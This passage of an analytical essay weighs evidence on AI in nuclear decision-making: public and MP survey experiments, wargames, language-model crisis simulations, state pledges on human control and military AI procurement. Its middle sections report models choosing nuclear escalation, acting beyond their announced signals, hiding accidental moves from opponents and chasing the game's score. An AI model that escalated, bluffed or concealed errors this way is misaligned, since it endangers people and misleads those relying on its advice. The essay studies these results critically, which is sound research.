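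The first experiment used 800 members of the British public, each of whom read one version. The second used about 1,060 and softened the wording, dropping a sentence which said that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision. The third used 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both versions in random order. This table shows the effect of automating the threat:

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked | Support for attacking anyway | Belief that Russia would launch by accident |
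|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Up 12.3 points (p < 0.001) | Down (p < 0.05) | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Up | No significant change | Up |
| 117 MPs | No significant change (about 39% either way) | Down about 9 points (p ≈ 0.02) | No significant change |

The public found the automated threat more believable in both experiments, but it made them significantly less willing to fight only in the first. The MPs were less willing to fight even though they didn't find the threat more believable. This is a problem for the theory, which says that people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought voters would more readily accept an unprecedented threat as a reason for backing down. Either explanation could be true,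 but the researchers proposed both after seeing the results.

The result for MPs is also the weakest statistically. The nine-point effect amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs. With three outcomes tested, a p-value of about 0.02 is reasonable but not strong evidence. Showing each MP both versions makes a small effect easier to detect in a small sample, but it also lets the MP notice exactly what has changed. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this seldom distorts results much.

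*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also included a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat under human control and 39.1% after an automated one. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from making the threat explicit.

That version says automation has an advantage "in a limited set of circumstances", and the scenario shows how limited they are. Russia has already invaded, Putin has announced the system, and trusted intelligence agencies confirm that it is switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on without revealing the software, and it would have an incentive to bluff. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (*War on the Rocks*, 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful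 but modest" and expect most leaders to avoid automating launches. They also argue that a threat could work without complete certainty, because even a reasonable chance that the system exists might worry the other side. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot show it because they did not vary how certain people were that the system existed.

These experiments identify a temptation to automate threats, but they don't measure how many governments would give in to it. They also don't show that an automated threat makes war more likely. If NATO backed down, there might be no fighting, though Estonia would lose out. But it is quite possible that NATO would not back down, since 42% to 47% of the first public sample still supported crossing Putin's line, and then a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war.

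### Wargames

Survey participants answer alone, while governments usually decide in groups. In a wargame, players take the roles of officials, argue with each other and respond to events. Wargames are more realistic but also more expensive, and one forceful player can change the result for a whole team.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a wargame on a related subject, the hacking of nuclear command systems. Its 580 players handled a crisis in which they might have a way to hack the enemy's system, a weakness in their own, or both. The results give some support to both pessimists and sceptics. Fear about their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, though the weakness did encourage some to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. The greater danger came from players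 who were overconfident about their hacking tools and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

This counts somewhat against the argument that a government which fears for its weapons will strike first, and somewhat in favour of Horowitz's view that the worst danger comes from trusting a technology too much. The evidence is indirect because the technology was hacking and the players had no AI adviser. They also decided in teams, so there are far fewer than 580 independent results.

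Governments run their own games with more senior players, but the public seldom sees the results. Schwartz and Horowitz cite press reports that the Biden administration simulated Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, including a demand that the West stop all military aid. They want NATO to run similar games on automated threats. None of the studies described here tested how teams handle a nuclear crisis with an AI adviser.

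### From a survey to a command post

Participants in these experiments and wargames faced no real consequences, whether they were cadets identifying aircraft or MPs voting to defend Estonia. Real officers might check a warning much more carefully, and real leaders might be more reluctant to launch than students answering a survey. But they would also be frightened and tired, and they might have years of good experience with the software instead of four practice rounds. A real system might also combine thousands of indicators that nobody could check in time. The effect in a real crisis could therefore be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest.

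The choice of participants may matter less than it seems. *Delegating Destruction* reports that, in an analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 experimental effects measured in both elites and the public, over 98% did not differ in direction between the two groups and almost 90% did not differ in size. But other studies have found large gaps between elites and the public in their support for using nuclear weapons, and the MPs differed from the public on whether automation made the threat believable. None of the participants was a warning officer or a head of government.

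The missing chain of command is a bigger problem, because experiments on one person at a time cannot show how much protection extra officers would add. They add much less when they all rely on the same screen. Three officers who each had the cadets' 8.3% chance of following a wrong AI would all be fooled by about one in 1,750 false warnings if their errors were independent, but perhaps by one in 12 if they were not.

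The experiments establish that some people will follow a machine's wrong answer when they could have checked it, which fits the lesson of the Patriot accidents. There is also fair evidence that people's skill at the task and what they know about the adviser's testing affect how much they rely on it, so training and honest information about reliability are worth trying.

These results cannot be converted into a probability of war. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers set the AI to be wrong half the time, which no military would accept, so they could measure how people respond to errors but not how often errors would occur. Suppose an operator has an 8.3% chance of believing an AI warning system when it reports a nonexistent attack. If the system made that error once a year, the operator would be fooled about once every 12 years; if it made the error once a century, about once every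 1,200 years. The experiments do not show which rate is more realistic, and in both cases a leader would still have to decide to launch.

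## Simulated crises played by language models

In the experiments above, people received advice that researchers had written in advance. Other researchers have let language models make the choices themselves, to see how readily they recommend or order nuclear attacks. This work bears on the claim that AI advisers will push leaders towards escalation, but two studies from 2026 seem to have found opposite results. In one, 95% of simulated crises reached tactical nuclear use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets short of an all-out attack. In the other, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Both studies tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap.

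### Two machine leaders and a ladder of 30 steps

The 95% comes from *AI Arms and Influence*, by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a small army. Beta has 347 warheads, 140 army divisions and a leader whom the instructions describe as unpredictable and dramatic.

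In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 steps: eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten nuclear ones. Payne scored the steps from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres), but he showed the models only the descriptions.

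The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so one game changes a percentage by about seven points.

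| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% (1 of 14) |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% (2 of 14) |

### What the 95% counts

Payne's paper uses 95% for two different things. In the results, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". Later, in a discussion of the nuclear taboo, it is the share of games in which tactical nuclear weapons were used. Since 95% of 21 games is 20 games, both statements can be true.

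King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the figure in its milder sense, to mean signalling. AI Frontiers wrote that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which turns a share of games into a share of occasions.

The figure for tactical use may also be somewhat too high. It appears to count every step with a score of 450 or more, but two of those steps (850 and 950) are only threats against cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat when neither side had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these were three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the true rate would still be very high, at 17 games out of 21, or 81%.

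The one game that never reached 450 was GPT-5.2 against itself. It ran for all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

Counting moves instead of games gives a much lower figure. The models made about 650 moves. Payne lists 28 at 450 or above, the level the paper calls tactical use. His list leaves out moves made in the last turn of a game, because he needed a following turn to see how the opponent responded. If both sides had also made a move at 450 or above in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70. So between about 4% and 11% of moves were at 450 or above.

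### Rules that rewarded escalation

A player in this game could win by starting an all-out nuclear war. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose strategic war in the same turn. If only one side did so and gained enough territory, the game ended before the other could retaliate. This happened in both games in which GPT-5.2 reached strategic war. Because the game could end before a second strike, it left out the main reason real leaders hold back, which is fear of retaliation.

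The scoring also discounted threats, giving a threat against cities its full value in territory only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Some scenarios also described restraint as fatal. The first-strike scenario stated that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and another said that all options must be considered.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating move they made was to return to starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding lost points and the scenarios included warnings against it. The models evidently tracked the score, because GPT-5.2 explained one of its nuclear attacks by writing that it was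 "losing on the only victory metric (territory)".

Payne also reports that nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. This is very weak evidence about deterrence between governments, because the models lost points for backing down and no real city was in danger.

The study's best defence is that its rules did not force any model to escalate. GPT-5.2 played four games without a deadline against the other models and lost all four, mostly because it would not match their escalation. All the models played under the same scoring system, so the differences between them are more informative than the overall rate of nuclear use. But each model played a side only 14 times, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. His labels, such as "calculating hawk" for Claude and "madman" for Gemini, imply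 more stable personalities than so few games can establish.

### Accidents that only made things worse

Payne added random accidents to imitate the confusion of war. When a model chose a nuclear step, the program sometimes replaced it with a step one to three places higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

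Accidents in the simulation never made a move milder, although in reality an order may not arrive or a missile may not launch. The escalation ladder also has few steps near the top, so a three-step accident could turn a model's decision to move tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front into the use of one.

Two of the three strategic nuclear wars in the tournament were accidents of this kind. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one step below all-out war. In the other, it had chosen a series of tactical strikes, three steps below. Only Gemini chose strategic war deliberately, and it did so once, which is about 2% of the 42 sides played in the tournament.

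Payne reports these accidents openly and treats them as evidence that GPT-5.2 was trying to stop short of total war. But the paper is inconsistent. Payne also writes that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000" and, in some footnotes, that the model chose strategic war. The 14% in the table counts accidents as the model's own decisions, and the other columns may include accidents too.

A simulation of a nuclear crisis can reasonably include accidents, given how many false alarms there have been. A fairer version would allow accidents in both directions and report the models' choices separately from the program's changes to them.

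After an accident, no model ever told its opponent that the move had been unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Opponents tended to interpret accidents as deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, failing to explain an accident could be extremely dangerous. But human players might also have kept quiet if they thought looking reckless would help them win.

### What the deadlines changed

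GPT-5.2 escalated more and won more often in games with a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of the six sides it played without a deadline, but in all eight it played with one. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one, while Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

The deadline games also had different scenarios, including the one that required a first strike, so the deadline may not have caused all of this. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when nothing enforced the deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline mattered.

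These results do not support the separate claim that faster warfare leaves leaders too little time to think, because the models did not have to think faster as the deadline approached. The deadline meant that the opponent could not answer the last move, which would tempt many human players as well.

The deadline effect matters more for anyone who tests models. A tester who had run GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was very restrained, perhaps too restrained to be useful, and would have badly misjudged how it behaves when defeat is certain.

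The games also bear on James Johnson's argument that AI would make signalling between leaders harder. GPT-5.2's moves matched its public signals about 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's signals were fairly reliable at low levels of conflict, but on nuclear steps scoring above 200 it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its moves. This supports Johnson's argument a little, though human leaders bluff too, and Payne had no human players for comparison.

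### 380,000 answers to separate questions

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked models for advice on separate situations instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about nuclear escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to turn these into 9,514 prompts, which each of eight models answered five times.

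In the escalation questions, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In one scenario, conventional strikes destroy half of a country's nuclear arsenal.

Models chose one of the two nuclear options, threat or use, in 8% to 23% of their answers, and nearly all of these answers were threats. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest. Claude never chose nuclear use, while Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9% of answers. Gemini also chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, so a single ranking from cautious to aggressive would be misleading.

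A model's behaviour in a crisis did not predict its answers on other subjects. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it declined to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven. All eight models advised against building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of answers.

#### How consistent the answers were

The models were often inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43% of the time, and this rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

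The 43% figure is a strict measure of consistency because it counts only prompts where all five answers matched. A model that gave its favourite answer 84.5% of the time on every prompt would match on all five for only about 43% of prompts (0.845 to the fifth power). However, such a model would give at least four matching answers on about 82% of prompts, and the real figure was 67%. The models must therefore have favoured one answer fairly strongly on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The researchers also used a setting that allows random variation in the answers, so part of the disagreement comes from the test. A less random setting would probably make the answers more consistent, but not better.

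Jensen and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they do not know how consistent human experts would be. Their finding does show that asking a model once is a poor way to learn what it tends to recommend. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear answers, but 78% of those answers came from prompts to which it also gave at least one non-nuclear answer.

#### What shifted them

On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and about 10% when advising the United States. These differences may reflect national policy rather than bias, since some countries, such as Pakistan, openly threaten early nuclear use, and a good adviser would take that into account. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

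Wording that added pressure mattered less. Adding one sentence about a threat to the country's survival and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear answers for only three models. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek, and GPT-5.2's was 4.2 points.

The list of options could also have shaped the answers. To check this, the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all four subjects, models proposed 40 alternatives, only one with a nuclear element. Many of the alternatives combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Human advisers would presumably do the same, so the five-option format probably makes the models look blunter than in ordinary use.

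### Why one study says 95% and the other under 2%

The largest part of the difference arises because Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the benchmark's figures are shares of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move had a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, 47% of games would include it. At 9% per move, 95% would. Moves in a real game are not independent, because one side's escalation provokes the other, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare choice can appear in nearly every game.

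Putting both studies on the same basis removes much of the gap between them. The table also shows how a player choosing at random would behave. For Payne's games, the figure in the first row is a minimum because it is based on the 268 nuclear-level moves that had a following turn.

| | Payne's games, share of moves | Benchmark, share of escalation answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat, signal or use | At least 41% | 8% to 23%, depending on the model |
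| The same, at random | 33% | 40% |
| Nuclear use | About 4% to 11%, including threats against cities | Under 2% |
| The same, at random | 20% | 20% |

Models in Payne's games still chose nuclear-level steps more often than a random player would, while models in the benchmark chose them less often. This is partly because his ladder counts milder steps as nuclear, such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The rules probably also contributed, because the benchmark had no score, no opponent and no reward for taking territory.

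Repeated play also lets a crisis build up. In Payne's games, a model might face an enemy that had already used nuclear weapons and broken its word twice, with two turns left and the war nearly lost. The benchmark's questions did not build on one another. Payne also cast the models as leaders with a reputation to defend, while the benchmark described them as advisers.

The benchmark is closer than Payne's games to how a government might use a model as an adviser, and its sample is far larger. The games are better at revealing behaviour that appears only after many moves, but Payne's 95% is not a good estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike.

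### Earlier studies and newer models

In the 2024 study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in simulated conflicts. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models' answers in a crisis between the United States and China with those of national-security experts, which neither of the newer studies did. They found that the models "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers. Payne summarises this as models being "significantly more aggressive", which is stronger than the original wording. The exercise had no nuclear options, so it cannot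 show whether experts would have been more reluctant than models to use nuclear weapons.

Also in 2024, Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording the prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions in a military crisis simulation. The benchmark's results on repeated answers suggest that later models have the same problem.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether a language's cultural associations could make models more restrained. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese than in English. The rates from Payne's games and the benchmark may therefore not hold for a government that works in another language, since both were in English.

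The models from 2024 are long out of date, and all three models that Payne tested now have successors. This limits what anyone can conclude about current systems, but some tendencies may last. Payne saw strong parallels with an earlier tournament, in which he and a colleague had older models play a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. The resemblance suggests that such tendencies persist, but it is much weaker evidence than if Payne had predicted it. Researchers would have to repeat the simulated nuclear crises with each new model to find out whether it is more cautious than earlier ones.

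### From a simulation to a government

These studies are good evidence that language models sometimes choose nuclear threats, that models differ in their behaviour, and that the same model can change its answer when the situation changes or even when it stays the same. They are much weaker evidence that AI makes nuclear war more likely.

Almost any player trying to win Payne's game would probably have used nuclear weapons at some point. The 95% result would therefore have been nearly as likely if AI advisers were harmless in practice as if they were dangerous. That puts the likelihood ratio close to 1, so the result should change a reader's mind very little. The evidence would be far more informative if it showed that models recommended nuclear use much more often than experienced officials did in the same scenarios and under the same rules.

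Simulations without people also leave out the human behaviour that makes wargames useful to strategists. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that wargame data are fundamentally human, because players bring professional beliefs and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. A model trained on what strategists have written may reproduce some of this, but it has no career or family at risk and no allies to consult.

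Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic use, further from the president, is Shanahan's example of a language model that helps staff define a problem. Such a system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, so it might behave quite differently from the models in these tests. Its users could also ignore its advice, or follow it only when they already agreed.

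Inconsistent answers create a risk that officials will repeat a question until a model gives the answer they want. If a model recommended a nuclear threat 20% of the time when asked about some crisis, an official who asked five times would have a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could then show the president only that answer. The model would have added only the appearance of independent support. Jensen and colleagues raise a related concern, that software which readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem more normal.

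No one has demonstrated either effect in a real government. Judging how likely they are would require knowing which models governments have bought, what questions their staff may ask, and who sees the answers.

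## What nuclear-armed states say, buy and deploy

Governments reveal some of what they do with language models in official statements, in notices that invite companies to bid, and in the weapons they display or use. This is evidence about real systems, which no experiment or simulation can provide. But governments choose what to publish and have reasons to sound careful.

### What governments have promised

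Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they have not all promised the same thing. Jensen and colleagues give the count of seven, citing the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026.

| State | Where it made the statement | What the statement covers |
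|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review; report to the 2026 non-proliferation conference | Informing the president's decision and carrying it out |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, August 2022 | Informing the decision and carrying it out |
| United Kingdom | The same joint paper; defence AI strategy, June 2022 | The same, plus "human political control" at all times |
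| Russia | Report to the 2026 non-proliferation conference | A "decisive role" for human judgment in the nuclear field |
| China | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of weapons systems |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Support for the principle, which it urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse |

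The American promise of 2022 is among the broadest. It keeps a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" could extend the promise beyond the launch order to early warning and advice. In May 2026 the Trump administration kept "informing" and added "in all cases", but dropped "all actions critical to". A lawyer could read the new version as requiring one person somewhere in the process rather than one at every critical step. The Arms Control Association treats the new version as a reaffirmation, and there is no public sign that anyone meant the change to matter.

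Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 is narrower. According to its main sentence, quoted in *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that people must act to carry out a presidential order. Software that assessed an attack or drafted the president's options would not obviously conflict with this.

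Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is significant because the two countries are rivals, but they did not define control or arrange any way to check it. Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It argues correctly that these terms have no clear definition in international law, though the objection is also convenient for Russia.

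These promises are weak evidence about what the governments are building. Suppose that 95% of governments with no plan to automate nuclear decisions would make such a promise, and that 85% of those with a secret plan would too. A promise should then lower a 30% estimate of the chance of a secret plan only to about 28%. Promises may still be useful, since legislators and officers can object if a government breaks one.

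Silence is also hard to interpret. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can't be expected to announce rules for them. North Korea's case is more worrying, because its 2022 nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This may refer to standing orders to officers rather than to a machine.

The pattern offers little support for Horowitz's prediction that insecure states would be less willing to accept agreements on human control. North Korea fits the prediction, but Pakistan, which he also expected to find automation tempting, supports the principle of human control. None of these statements is binding, so they are only a weak test of the prediction.

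### Votes and talks since late 2025

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school.

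These states had possible reasons to reject the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), even though most of them had already promised human control. The resolution opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A state that intends to keep its weapons has a reason to reject that sentence whatever it plans to do with AI. The resolution's demand also covers whole command systems, which is more than some of the states had promised.

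The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation also criticised a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime". The votes therefore show that these governments do not want the United Nations to write the rules, but tell us much less about what the governments are installing.

Talks in 2026 did not produce a binding rule either. The review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In June, states and outside organisations held an "informal exchange" in Geneva, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such gathering on military AI under UN auspices. In December, 75 states at a review of the treaty banning nuclear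 weapons called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that meeting.

The most promising change is between Washington and Beijing. In July, the Arms Control Association reported in a fact sheet that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice. In September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China on advanced AI, according to Axios. The two governments could use the dialogue to agree on what human control means in NC3, but the incident channel does not limit what either side installs.

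Even if states agreed to limit AI, compliance would be hard to verify, as Lin (2025) acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin recommends that states manage the risk partly by restricting themselves. That is probably realistic, but outsiders would again have to rely on states' promises.

### What China's military has asked companies to build

Requests to suppliers are usually better evidence than promises, because a military that wants equipment has to describe it. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that China's People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to help select and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. Their "AI-related" category is broad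 and includes virtual-reality equipment and data storage.

Some of the requests are relevant to the claim that AI advisers could influence leaders in a crisis. The Chinese military wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data to forecast political tensions. At least one request was for a system to help commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Probasco and colleagues write that the Chinese military sees such tools as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. A military that distrusts its officers may be more willing to trust software, which would weaken the argument that commanders will be too cautious to rely on it.

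If Chinese leaders come to depend on these systems, software may interpret American signals before they do. Probasco and colleagues suggest that Washington may have to rethink how it signals during a crisis. Software that counts hostile words could classify a public warning as a threat, even if the warning was meant to calm things down. The concern is plausible, but the requests do not show whether any supplier delivered a working system or whether a senior leader has used one.

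Many other requests concerned finding submarines. The military wanted AI to identify underwater objects from sonar and to build three-dimensional images of small ones. It also wanted a global model of the underwater environment based on satellite measurements of sea-surface height and temperature. The requests show a strong interest in undersea tracking but do not establish that it would work.

AI Frontiers drew a reassuring conclusion from this CSET report, writing that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". That may be true of the documents, but the report does not establish it. It does not discuss nuclear weapons, say whether its authors looked for nuclear requests, or count requests by military task.

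The documents are also unlikely to reveal a nuclear programme. They exclude anything classified, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and they were meant to attract companies new to military work. A government would be unlikely to hire a new supplier for its nuclear command system this way. Other researchers cannot easily repeat the search, because the requests are no longer online and the CSET report does not cite individual documents.

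Yuan (2026) writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that Chinese interest in military AI includes early warning, command and decision-making "for both conventional and nuclear domains". That passage describes general interests and does not identify a nuclear programme, so it does not refute AI Frontiers. But it makes the absence of nuclear requests from public tenders less reassuring.

Yuan also reports that Chinese analysts worry AI-enabled American surveillance could locate China's nuclear forces on land and at sea, leaving them open to precision strikes. This supports one premise of the argument from fear, that rivals may believe AI is exposing their weapons, although these analysts do not command the weapons themselves.

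### How much silence should reassure

The value of finding nothing depends on how likely the search was to find something if it was there. Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 30% chance, an invented figure, that a state has a secret programme to use AI in nuclear decisions. Researchers then search the open documents and find no trace of one.

If open documents would reveal such a programme only 5% of the time, the search finds nothing 95% of the time when the programme exists and always when it does not. The calculation is

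(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 / 0.985, or about 29%.

The search has barely changed the probability that the programme exists. If the documents would reveal the programme 80% of the time, the chance of finding nothing when it exists is 20%, and the probability that it exists falls to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%.

| Chance that the search would reveal a real programme | Probability of a programme after finding nothing |
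|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |

The first row is probably closest for the Chinese requests. A request would have had to appear in public, and the researchers would have had to notice it and mention it in a report on other subjects. If the chances of those two steps were 10% and 50%, the search had a 5% chance of revealing the programme.

Searching more sources helps only if the sources are independent. Five independent searches that each had a 5% chance of success would lower the 30% probability to about 25%. If the same secrecy rule kept the programme out of all five, the probability would fall only to 29%, as it would after one search. An article that repeats the conclusion of an earlier one adds no evidence.

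### American plans

US officials have been fairly open about wanting to use AI in the nuclear enterprise. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the statement, which Hays quotes, he also saw opportunities to move towards "adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". He added that AI would remain subordinate to humans and repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop.

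Cotton's statement to Congress that he wanted AI for nuclear command is difficult to square with Shanahan's judgment, six months later, that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Both could be right if Cotton mainly had planning and engineering tools in mind. He asked for data scientists and referred to digital engineering, which suggests early work. Still, his statement is evidence against the claim that militaries have no interest in AI for nuclear command.

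AI could also enter nuclear systems through routine modernisation. Hays writes that many parts of the American system use analogue technology, that the military is only now replacing them with digital equipment, and that responsibility for this work is split among several organisations. Each office could add a modest AI feature to its own part without anyone examining how the features work together, though Hays does not report that this has happened.

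New weapons can shorten the time leaders have to decide, even if command systems stay the same. AI Frontiers argues that AI-enabled hypersonic gliders, such as Russia's Avangard, could cut that time from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10, because they manoeuvre around sensors. This probably overstates the effect on the United States, because its satellites can detect the heat of the rocket that launches the glider, much as they would detect an ordinary missile. The glider's path may still delay radar confirmation and make its target hard to predict, which would leave leaders with worse information. It is unclear how much of this comes from AI and how much from the glider's shape and speed.

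### Perimeter and Poseidon

In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, still existed and was on combat duty. He had good reason to say so whether or not it was true, because automatic retaliation deters only an enemy that believes it exists. The term "combat duty" also leaves unclear how much of the system is automatic and whether it stays switched off until a crisis.

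The original system predates modern machine learning, but it is evidence of why a state might automate retaliation. Pessimists can point out that a government that feared losing its leaders was willing to automate part of its response. Sceptics can reply that, on the usual account, it still left the last step to an officer.

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Vladimir Putin unveiled it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Its performance and readiness for service remain disputed, and nobody outside Russia can say how much AI it uses.

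A person would presumably order the launch of a Poseidon torpedo. But at 100 kilometres an hour, a journey of 8,000 kilometres would take 80 hours. Radio hardly penetrates deep water, so software might have to steer for more than three days with little chance of receiving new orders, and two governments could agree a ceasefire in that time. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile either, but its flight lasts only about half an hour.

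Such a weapon could still satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. An officer who chose the target and approved the launch would meet that requirement, however long the weapon then travelled alone.

### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

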